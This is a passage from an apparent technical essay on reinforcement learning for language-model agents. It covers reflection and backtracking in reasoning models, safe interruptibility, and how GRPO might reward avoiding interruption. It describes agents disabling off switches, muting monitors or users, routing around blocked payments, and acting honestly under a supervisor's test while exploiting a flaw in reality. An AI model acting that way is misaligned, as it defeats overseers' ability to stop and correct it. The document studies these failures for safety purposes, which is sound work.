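The model makes this change without any outside message, but its own calculations show that 34 is a dead end, so the change counts as a plan revision rather than a plan reversal.

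### The growth of reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known report of such behaviour is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It describes a model called R1-Zero, which the company made by applying GRPO to a pretrained model without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. Neither scored the reasoning itself. During 10,400 training steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

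DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", in the model's reasoning and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one example, the model stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, declared an "aha moment" and went back to the start of the derivation. DeepSeek concluded that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop such strategies by itself.

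The counts are hard to interpret because the responses also got much longer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 mathematics questions and found that R1-Zero's correct responses were eight times as long. If DeepSeek's figure is a raw count, reflective words may not have become more frequent per page. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, about when "wait" spiked, and reports that length and accuracy both jumped at that point. A higher limit leaves more room to start again, as spare steps do for the flight agent.

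Some of the extra length may be a side effect of GRPO. Liu and colleagues argue that averaging over each response's tokens pushes a model towards longer wrong answers, because each token in a longer answer gets a smaller penalty. When they removed both the averaging and the division by the group's standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. So GRPO can encourage long searches that never lead to a reward.

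### Where the habit comes from

Liu and colleagues also challenged the claim that reinforcement learning had created the reflection. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind R1-Zero, on the same questions, and counted a response as reflective only if it contained a listed keyword and a second language model also flagged it. The base model already reflected fairly often. One response broke off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more, so training had amplified an existing behavior.

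Two other papers report similar findings. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and found that they had some ability to recover from it throughout pretraining. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found self-reflection in a small pretrained Qwen2.5 model, though far less often than in a version fine-tuned on a reasoning model's outputs.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether such prior habits affect what reinforcement learning can achieve. They gave two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical training on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen backtracked and checked its results much more often than Llama.

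To test whether this difference was the cause, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write example solutions that displayed particular behaviours, then fine-tuned Llama on them before the reinforcement learning. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen when the examples showed backtracking, but stayed at 30–35% when they contained only placeholder text of the same length, so longer responses alone didn't help. Examples that all ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones if the reasoning showed the same behaviours.

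Some of the examples combined backtracking and checking with two other behaviours, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Reinforcement learning then strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened the other two. Setting subgoals is the most like planning ahead, so in this case training favoured changing course over planning. Backtracking and setting subgoals don't necessarily compete, though, because subgoals persisted when the examples combined them only with backtracking.

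Gandhi and colleagues explain their results by noting that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts. If a model never backtracks, or never succeeds when it does, the reward can't reinforce backtracking.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model that almost never used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18 cases. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that started without the word began using it when developers fine-tuned them on written reasoning. The table shows some of the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

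| Model and training | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, reinforcement learning | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → below 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning (the exception) | 71.2% → 79.0% | below 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fine-tuning on written reasoning | 35.8% → 89.5% | below 0.01 → 3.25 |
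| OLMo-3-7B, reinforcement learning | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 512 examples with "wait" | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

In the last two rows, the models often used "wait" before reinforcement learning, but training more than doubled its rate in one and eliminated it in the other. The starting model doesn't fully explain such differences. When Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, its use of "wait" fell to 0.81 times the original rate. After 400 steps of the developers' training run, it had risen to 1.58 times.

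The word vanished from the Qwen model's responses even when the researchers raised the length limit from 3,072 tokens to 8,192, so something in the training other than a tight limit must have contributed. The lower limit did favor short responses. Nearly half of the model's responses ran into it before reinforcement learning and so earned nothing, and training shortened the average response from 2,466 tokens to 767.

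These results concern the use of a word, and a model can backtrack without using it. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen at first wrote out its checks, noting for instance that a product was too high. Later in training, it tried one solution after another until one worked. A count of reflective phrases would have fallen, although the model was still searching.

### Second thoughts with and without an error

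Whether a model has a reason to reconsider matters more for the question of commitment than how often it does so. Kou and colleagues measured this by giving models the first part of a correct solution, or a copy of it with one arithmetic error, and recording whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. The table gives the results for the OLMo model.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
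|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |

Reconsidering after an error can lead to a plan revision. Reconsidering after correct steps can lead to a plan reversal, although it does little harm if the model checks its work and carries on. Training raised the first rate by 27 percentage points and the second by less than six. To measure how well the word separates the two cases, the researchers used a standard statistic:

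d′ = z(rate after an error) − z(rate after correct steps)

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that reconsidered equally often in both cases would have a d′ of zero. OLMo's d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so training with a score only at the end made the model reconsider more often and with better targeting.

This is the most direct evidence that an outcome reward can improve plan revision, but it comes from a single training run and from errors the researchers inserted. When OLMo's developers first fine-tuned the same base model on written reasoning, reinforcement learning then changed these rates much less.

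Using a language model to identify revisions can mislead. Kou and colleagues asked experts to label 60 sentences from before and after OLMo's training. By the experts' labels, the rate of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another's showed a rise. Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to classify behaviours, so their behaviour counts deserve some caution, but their accuracy comparisons don't depend on its labels.

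More reflection also doesn't guarantee better answers. Liu and colleagues collected 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, and compared the responses that included reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. But a model may reflect more when an attempt is going badly, so this comparison could understate how much reflection helps.

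### When backtracking is worth its cost

Backtracking uses tokens that a model could use for a fresh, independent attempt. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on four-number Countdown and hard Sudoku puzzles. They trained small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. For each game, one model learned from complete records of a program's searches, including dead ends, and then searched the same way within a single long response. The other learned only from correct solutions, made many short attempts, and was counted as successful if any was right.

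The researchers gave both approaches the same amount of computation rather than the same number of tokens. The difference matters because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation needed for attention grows faster than the length of the response. Attention takes about eight times as much computation for one response of 4,096 tokens as for eight responses of 512.

With equal computation, backtracking did worse than independent attempts on Countdown and better on Sudoku. One likely reason is that Sudoku requires a deeper search. Countdown with four numbers takes only three operations, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill, and a wrong digit may not lead to a contradiction until much later. When the researchers joined two Countdown puzzles, the advantage of independent attempts shrank and sometimes reversed. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku,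 the larger model's advantage from backtracking also shrank, though the results for a smaller model were unclear.

The quality of the training examples also mattered. The Countdown search program solved only 57% of its puzzles, and the model that imitated it learned its inefficiencies. Making that model larger didn't help, whereas the model trained on correct solutions improved with size. A model trained on recorded searches with one step left out of each solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, up from 102, apparently because it learned to do that step without writing it down.

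Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further with GRPO, rewarding only correct solutions. The backtracking model improved from solving 51% of the test puzzles to nearly 70%, well above the search program it had learned from. It also began to search differently from that program, so the outcome reward made it less tied to a fixed way of searching. The other model improved to 41% on its first attempt, but its attempts became more alike and extra ones helped less.

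Independent attempts help on puzzles like Countdown because a program can check eight solutions and keep the right one. Other tasks often don't allow this, since an agent booking a flight can't buy eight tickets and then choose among them. When actions have lasting consequences, agents have more need to notice a mistake and recover from it within a single attempt.

A model can also learn to recognise mistakes without learning to make them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, fine-tuned models on partial Countdown solutions that ended in a wrong step followed by a special backtrack symbol. They left the wrong step out of the training objective, so the model learned to produce the symbol after an error but not to make the error. This training was supervised and used no reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B.

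| Training and method of answering | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only, one answer | 28.6% |
| With backtracking examples, one answer | 28.9% |
| With backtracking examples, 32 samples, no going back | 70.7% |
| With backtracking examples, 32 samples, going back once | 73.5% |

The model did little better than before when it gave only one answer. Nearly all of the gain came from taking many samples, discarding those the model had marked as mistaken and choosing the most probable of the rest. Going back and trying again added only about three percentage points. When the researchers used a separate reward model to choose among 32 samples, accuracy was just 25.6%. Recognising failure therefore improved accuracy far more here than resuming from an earlier point did.

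Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions its searches had found. After three rounds, its single answers were better than the ones it found by searching. A model that has learned from backtracking may thus backtrack less because it makes fewer mistakes, so less backtracking doesn't by itself mean that a model has become more stubborn.

### Changes of mind before and after an answer

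A *latent reasoning* model reasons without writing anything down, by passing its internal state through the same layers many times before it produces a word. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied one such model, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn was trained with a randomly chosen number of passes each time, so it can answer after any pass. This let Cui and Ye track its preferred answer through 30 passes on each of 260 multiple-choice questions.

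Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes and another then led for at least three and became the final answer. For example, when asked how starfish are classified, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". Backtracking occurred in 32% of cases, and these cases had 34% higher accuracy than the rest. In 72% of them, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which is usually the most tempting one. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%. A third would be a fairer baseline, because their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100%, but 72% is well above both.

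The new answer was correct 52% of the time, so the model often replaced one wrong answer with another. But the abandoned answers counted here were all wrong, so keeping them would have been worse. The comparison with the other 68% of cases is less informative because those cases may have involved different questions.

Cui and Ye write that the number of passes varied during Huginn's training, but they don't mention a reward for correct answers. Their results are evidence that a model can learn to revise its choices and that revising helps, but not that outcome rewards select for revising.

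Once a reasoning model has written down an answer, it seems less likely to change it. According to Kou and colleagues, *First Try Matters* (Kang et al., 2025) found that reflection after an answer mostly confirms it. They also cite work showing that suppressing words such as "wait" only slightly reduces the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning. Other work they cite found that changes of direction in the text tend to coincide with shifts in the model's internal beliefs, so some of the reflection is real.

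These findings are compatible with frequent backtracking, since a model can try many routes before its first answer and then keep that answer. A high rate of confirmation also doesn't prove that a model resists correction. If its first answers were right 90% of the time, a perfect checker would confirm 90% of them. A better test is how often the model changes wrong answers, and inserting known errors is a useful way to measure that. Still, the findings mean that a long passage of reflection is weak evidence that the model was ready to change its answer.

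### Flexible means and fixed ends

Outcome rewards don't always select for rigid plans. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, these rewards strengthened backtracking in a model that already did some, and in Qin and colleagues' they improved how a model searched. As the OLMo run progressed, second thoughts followed errors more reliably. Training can also remove signs of reconsideration, as it did in the Qwen model that stopped using the word "wait".

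The evidence comes mainly from puzzles and mathematics, where a model can backtrack just by generating more tokens. An agent that has paid for a ticket can't undo the payment by writing "wait". Long tasks with irreversible steps may therefore reward more checking before an action and less changing course after it.

More importantly, these experiments are limited evidence about resisting correction because the goal stays the same in all of them. The models revise their approach, but nobody asks them to accept a new goal. In Countdown, the target is still 32 after the model has abandoned its third approach, and the program that scores the answer still checks for 32.

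A model can have one of these abilities without the other. Suppose a model working towards 32 has calculated 30 − 25 = 5 when someone changes the target to 60. It could accept the new target without undoing anything, because 5 × 3 × 4 = 60. Another model might discard all its calculations and start again, still aiming for 32. The second model changes its plan much more, but only the first has accepted the redirection. Testing whether a model accepts redirection requires changing the task, or at least having a user supply new information, while the model is working.

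Being good at switching methods could even make an agent harder to stop. Suppose a monitoring program blocks the flight agent's payment. An agent with a rigid plan might resubmit the same form until it ran out of steps, while one that had learned to look for another route after every failure might try a different card or website. If the blocked payments in its training had all been caused by technical faults, getting around them would have earned the reward, and nothing in that training would have taught the agent to treat a deliberate block differently.

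## When training teaches an agent to avoid interruption

An agent that learns to get around blocked payments does so because getting around them earned reward in training. Training can teach an agent to avoid interruption in the same way if four conditions hold:

1. Interruptions happen during training.
2. Interrupted episodes score lower than the others.
3. The agent can do something that changes the chance of an interruption.
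4. The agent tries this often enough for training to pick up the difference.

Even then, the result depends on how the learning algorithm treats the interrupted steps.

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, varied the first condition in a small grid. Their agent earns 10 points for each step it spends in a goal cell and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walks around the grid and occasionally presses a red button, which causes the agent to be moved away from the goal by remote control. The agent can go to the button and disable it.

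| When interruptions happen | Does the agent disable the button? | Points in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 9,967 |
| Only after training | No | 5,655 |
| During training | Yes | 9,945 |

To disable the button, the agent takes two extra steps away from the goal and loses 22 points, but it avoids losing more than 4,000. Disabling the button passes the test for precommitment because the expected loss from interruptions far exceeds the loss from preventing them. But the agent that first encountered interruptions after training tolerated them, because it had never lost points to them during training.

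An agent without such experience could still resist for other reasons. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an argument by Krakovna and Kramar that most reward functions consistent with an agent's training would disfavour shutdown in a suitably constructed new situation. That argument concerns how goals generalise, whereas in Riedl and Harrison's grid the training reward itself favoured disabling the button.

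An interrupted episode can score lower without a special penalty. The flight agent, for example, gets 0 if a stop order leaves it without a ticket. An agent can also avoid interruption without tampering with a button, by choosing work where it is less likely to be stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for an outdoor job is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

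Developers sometimes want an agent to learn from interruptions. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, train policies from emergency stops, with a reward of −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise. They show that many different policies can avoid stops, including useless ones. In one example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander that descends too fast near the ground. A method that optimised only for avoiding stops learned to stay away from the ground, while their own method, which also keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour, learned to land. An agent that disconnected its stop button would also get the same reward as one that gave nobody cause to stop it.

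### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents to learn their task as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one, such as stepping back from a cliff. After history h, the agent takes action a with probability

θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h)

Here π is the policy the agent is learning and π_INT is the one that replaces it. I(h) indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ_t is an upper limit on the probability that the interruption takes effect at time t. If θ_t were 1 from the start, an agent that people always stopped at the same place could never learn what lies beyond it. So θ_t starts below 1 and rises towards 1.

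A policy π is *safely interruptible* if, for any I and any π_INT, there is some sequence θ_t rising to 1 under which π becomes optimal for a future without interruptions. This means that, starting from the history the interrupted agent has produced so far, the difference in value between the best uninterrupted policy and π, also uninterrupted, must shrink to zero over time. A weaker version requires only that the average difference shrink to zero.

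The definition therefore concerns what the agent learns. It assumes that the agent obeys, because the override is part of how the agent acts.

An agent that maximises its actual reward can fail this test. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent in state 1 can collect 0.9 and stay there, or collect 1 and move to state 2. In state 2 it can collect another 1, but an operator may force it to take an action worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, always collecting 1 is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, this plan is worth at most 1.75, so the agent earns more by staying in state 1, where nobody interrupts it and the total is 1.8.

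Whether a learning algorithm reaches this policy can depend on one term in its update. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the future reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, they move the entry towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, the action the agent actually takes next)

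If an operator forces a bad action in state 2, Sarsa includes that action's low value in its estimate for moving there. Q-learning uses the value of the best action instead, whatever the agent does. It estimates a value of 2 for moving to state 2 and 1.9 for staying one more step in state 1, so it still prefers moving.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update it using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions. They also showed how to make an idealised agent safely interruptible in the weaker sense. This agent learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer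 could simulate. They left open whether the same is possible for policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly and now include GRPO.

### When the agent doesn't execute the action it chose

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to a wider range of interference. They added one element to the standard model of reinforcement learning:

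P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent executes action a in state s, given its policy π

Without interference, this is the probability that the policy chooses a. With interference, it can depend on the whole policy, because a supervisor might test the policy in simulation or inspect the network before letting the agent act. The model also covers physical damage to a robot and errors from compressing its network.

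An agent could reduce the interference in two ways. It could change its surroundings, for example by disabling an off switch or hiding from a supervisor. Or it could change its policy to one that doesn't trigger the interference, for example by making its network look harmless on inspection.

Langlois and Everitt compared four objectives, all of which lead to optimal policies when there is no interference:

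- *Reward maximisation* seeks the policy with the highest expected return, including the effects of any interference. Evolution strategies, which vary a policy at random and move towards the variants that score best, have this objective.
- *Bellman optimality* is the objective of Q-learning. It values an action by its reward plus the value of the best action in the next state.
- *Virtual policy value* uses the action the policy would choose in the next state. The corresponding algorithm is virtual Sarsa, much like Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version.
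- *Empirical policy value* uses the action the agent would actually execute in the next state, as ordinary Sarsa does.

The equations for Bellman optimality and virtual policy value don't contain P_A, so their solutions are the policies that would be optimal without interference, even if interference occurred throughout training. An agent with either objective has no incentive to prevent interference because its value estimates don't include the reward lost to it.

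Suppose the flight agent is about to open the payment page, where a monitoring program replaces half of the agent's payments with a stop. Payments that go through always produce a ticket. The agent could mute the monitor first, but this uses steps and lowers the agent's best possible success rate to 95%.

| Objective | Value of opening the page | Value of muting first | Does the agent mute? |
|---|---|---|---|
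| Reward maximisation | 0.50 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | 1.00 | 0.95 | No |
| Virtual policy value | 1.00 | 0.95 | No |
| Empirical policy value | 0.50 | 0.95 | Yes |

Empirical policy value takes later interference into account, so it can favour disabling an off switch in advance. But unlike reward maximisation, it assumes that the current action will go through, so it gives the agent no reason to disguise its policy. Its equations can also have no solution.

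One of Langlois and Everitt's experiments shows this difference. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task as intended gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 more in each case. Before the real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the policy exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

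| Algorithm | Preferred task | Policy in simulation | Policy in reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent would average a reward of 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept triggering the abort, while empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by choosing the simulation. Only evolution strategies learned to behave well in the test and then exploit the flaw in reality, though they needed orders of magnitude more data. Each algorithm learned the same behavior in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be preferable, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

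### An off switch and a bottle of whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a simple test of whether an agent will disable its off switch. The agent must walk through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent until the episode ends. A longer route passes a button that disables this interruption.

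They also designed a test in which ignoring interference is a mistake. A bottle of whisky worth 5 points stands on the way to a goal worth 50. If the agent drinks it, most of its later moves become random, and it takes much longer to reach the goal. A sensible agent would walk around the bottle.

Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on slightly modified versions of both tests:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
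|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Each algorithm gets one test right and the other wrong. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value the position after the drink as if the agent could still walk straight to the goal. The other two learn that it can't, but they learn in the same way how much the off switch reduces their reward. Virtual Sarsa's result on the off switch was less stable than the table suggests, because individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate.

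Leike and colleagues had suggested that the difference was between *on-policy* algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they are following, and *off-policy* algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn the value of a different policy. Virtual Sarsa is an exception because it is on-policy but still ignores interference.

Developers can sometimes get the desired behaviour in both tests by choosing which action to record in the training data. Q-learning ignores the interference if the data contain the action the agent executed, but treats it as a feature of the environment and takes it into account if they contain the action the agent chose. Developers would therefore record the chosen action for the whisky and the executed action for the off switch. This works only if the interference depends solely on the policy's choice in the current state.

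Leike and colleagues encountered this when they tested Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Rainbow ignored the off switch, as the theory predicts, only after they changed the program to record the executed action. The same detail may explain why Riedl and Harrison's agent disabled its button even though it used Q-learning. Remote control moved the agent to other cells, and if the program didn't record those moves as the agent's own actions, they would have looked like part of the environment.

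Language-model agents also meet both kinds of interference. The flight agent should learn to use another tool if a faulty one garbles half of its commands, but it shouldn't learn to use another payment route if a supervisor blocks half of its payments. Complete indifference to interruption isn't always desirable, though. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that should put its work in order before its operators switch it off for an hour at two every night.

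These results all come from very small systems. The simulation task has three states, the grids have at most 100 cells, and Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs are for algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action. A language model never visits most possible histories.

### Where GRPO falls

GRPO's updates depend on the final score rather than on an estimate of the next action's value, so if interruptions lower that score, the update reflects the loss. This puts GRPO closest to reward maximisation. The most similar algorithm in the gridworld experiments was A2C, which also adjusts the policy directly and learned to press the button that disables the stop. Even Rainbow stopped ignoring interference and quickly learned to avoid the whisky when each update used three steps of real rewards instead of one. GRPO in effect uses the rewards from every step.

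The match with reward maximisation isn't exact if the interference changes the recorded actions. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, an early method in the same family as GRPO, on a program that mostly executed the actions the policy rated least likely. Evolution strategies averaged 0.55 by learning to favour the worst action, so the program often executed the best one. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, slightly worse than the −0.46 of Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation to future work, but one likely reason is that REINFORCE treats each executed action as if the policy had chosen it.

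Language-model training sometimes includes a few tokens that the policy didn't choose. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cuts off a model's reasoning, adds a fixed sentence and a final answer, and trains on the result, arguing that such a short addition has little effect. But when a stop order only ends the rollout, the policy chose every token in it, so the problem doesn't arise.

Suppose the flight agent makes eight attempts. Six end with a ticket and score 1. A user stops the other two, so they score 0. The mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.58 and each interrupted attempt gets −1.73.

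This penalty teaches the agent to prevent interruptions if its rollouts differ in how easily a user can stop them. Say the agent muted the user in four of the eight rollouts, and both interruptions came in the other four.

| | Interrupted rollouts score 0 | Developers drop interrupted rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent mutes the user and succeeds (4 rollouts) | +0.58 each | 0 |
| Agent doesn't mute and succeeds (2 rollouts) | +0.58 each | 0 |
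| Agent doesn't mute and the user stops it (2 rollouts) | −1.73 each | No update |

Rollouts with muting have an average advantage of +0.58, and those without it have an average of −0.58. If developers drop the interrupted rollouts before they calculate the mean, only six scores of 1 remain, so every advantage is zero and training does not reinforce muting.

### What dropping interrupted rollouts does in general

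The result for these eight rollouts is a special case of a more general one. The derivation that follows is original and does not come from the literature. Let q be the probability that a rollout finishes without an interruption, and m the average score of the rollouts that do. Both depend on the policy. If interrupted rollouts score 0, the expected score is qm, and its slope with respect to the network's parameters is

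q × (slope of m) + m × (slope of q)

The term containing the slope of q is the pressure to avoid interruption. It exists whenever m is above zero and grows as the agent gets better at its task.

Now suppose developers drop the interrupted rollouts and use the mean score of the remaining rollouts as the baseline. Let R be a rollout's score and g the gradient of the log-probability of its actions. All averages below are over the uninterrupted rollouts.

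1. A rollout's probability among the survivors is its original probability, times its chance of escaping interruption, divided by q. The slope of the log of this probability is therefore g − (slope of log q).
2. Since probabilities add up to 1, this slope must average zero among the survivors. The average of g is therefore the slope of log q.
3. The slope of m is the average of R × (g − slope of log q), which equals the average of Rg minus m × (slope of log q).
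4. The update follows the average of (R − m)g. By step 2, this is also the average of Rg minus m × (slope of log q), so the update follows the slope of m.

The update therefore improves the score of uninterrupted rollouts and has no first-order term for the chance of interruption. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the update but not its direction, at least for a single task with scores of 0 and 1.

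The derivation assumes that the chance of interruption depends on what happens in the rollout and not directly on the network's parameters, so it doesn't cover a monitor that reads the network's internal activity. It also assumes fresh rollouts from the current policy and ignores GRPO's limit on the size of each change, its penalty for drifting from the reference model, and its averaging over tokens.

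It also matters whether developers exclude the interrupted rollouts before or after computing the group mean. If they left the zeros in the mean and excluded those rollouts only from the update, the six successes would still have advantages of +0.58. The update would then contain the term m(1 − q) × (slope of q) before division by the standard deviation. With q at 0.75, a quarter of the original pressure to avoid interruption would remain.

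According to *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), which applies GRPO to robots, leaving out part of a failed rollout's feedback doesn't change the average update if the omitted part averages zero, given what remains. Feedback about interruptions doesn't generally meet this condition, so dropping it changes what the agent learns.

### How dropping can still favour avoidance

Training can still teach an agent to prevent interruption when the update has no separate term for it, because preventing interruption may change the average score of the rollouts that are kept. Suppose that out of 100 attempts by the flight agent, 50 fail before payment, a monitor stops 25 of the 50 that reach payment, and the other 25 succeed. After developers drop the interrupted attempts, the success rate is 25 out of 75, or 33%. If the agent mutes the monitor, all 50 attempts that reach payment succeed, and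 the rate rises to 50%. Training therefore favours muting the monitor, even though interrupted rollouts never count as failures.

The agent learns to mute interruptions because the monitor steps in only when the agent is about to succeed. If interruptions came at random, muting would not change the average score. If users mostly stopped attempts that were going wrong, muting would lower the score, and training would favour leaving the controls alone.

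Dropping interrupted rollouts can also teach an agent to seek interruption. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example where one action is worth 1/2 and another 1/3, ignoring discounting. The worse action sometimes leads to a state where an operator always interrupts. Deleting those episodes raises the worse action's apparent value to 2/3, so the agent learns to choose it and gets interrupted more often. A flight-booking agent might come to prefer a dubious ticket seller if its operators interrupt every purchase there that goes wrong and then delete those episodes.

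*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions under which deletion works. It studies several agents that learn at once, such as two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car sometimes brakes, but not when the car behind is too close, so the car behind could learn to follow dangerously closely. The researchers delete only the interrupted steps, not whole episodes. They prove that this removes the influence of interruptions on each update if the learners receive a signal at every interruption, and if the probability of an interruption depends on the current state and actions and not on their result. The proof covers learners that store a value for each action, such as Q-learning. It doesn't extend to GRPO, which needs the final score of the whole rollout.

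### Unfinished rollouts in language-model training

Developers of language models already have to decide what to do with unfinished rollouts, which occur mostly when a response reaches its length limit or holds up the rest of the batch. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a trainer can treat the shorter limit as part of the task, continue the rollout in a later training step, treat the early stop as an outcome with its own reward, or exclude the unfinished rollout from the update.

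Excluding interrupted responses from training can stall learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run with a setting that ignored every response that hit the length limit, so that the model wouldn't learn from incomplete answers or be penalized for being cut off. Many good responses were long, and the setting discarded most of the batch. Too few responses remained in each group for their scores to differ, so the advantages collapsed and the reward stopped improving. The training loss didn't reveal the cause. Raising the length limit solved the problem, but there is no equivalent fix when a user orders an agent to stop.

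*TAILROLL* (2026) stops the slowest rollouts once enough others in their group have finished. It keeps the partial rollouts in the batch but masks them in the training loss. Other systems it describes postpone unfinished rollouts until a later step, which avoids wrongly scoring them as failures because they eventually get their real scores. Postponement suits a pause better than a stop order, since resuming the rollout in training would continue a task that the user wanted to end.

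These methods deal with stops that the training system imposes to save time, and the agent usually can't do much about them except write less. A user's stop order or a blocked payment is different because an agent with computer access may be able to prevent it. Yet a training program that records only whether a valid ticket exists at the end gives a reward of 0 both to an agent that obeyed a stop order and to one that ran out of steps.

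## Changing the instruction while the reward stays fixed

Developers usually write the scoring program before an episode begins, so it may not account for a user who changes their mind at step six and says a train would be better.

Suppose the agent gets the right flight 90% of the time. If it switches to the train at step six, it has less time left and succeeds only 60% of the time. The table gives its average score after such a message.

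| Training set-up | Carrying on with the flight | Switching to the train |
|---|---|---|
| No user ever changes the request | Never comes up | Never comes up |
| The program still checks for a flight | 0.9 | 0 |
| The program checks for the user's latest request | 0 | 0.6 |

### When no user changes the request

If no such message arrives in training, an agent that would follow the user's change of mind and one that wouldn't both score 0.9, and which one training produces depends only on generalisation. The lack of a reward difference may also do harm. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when the surrounding context makes the next action predictable, a model can learn that action while relying little on the task description.

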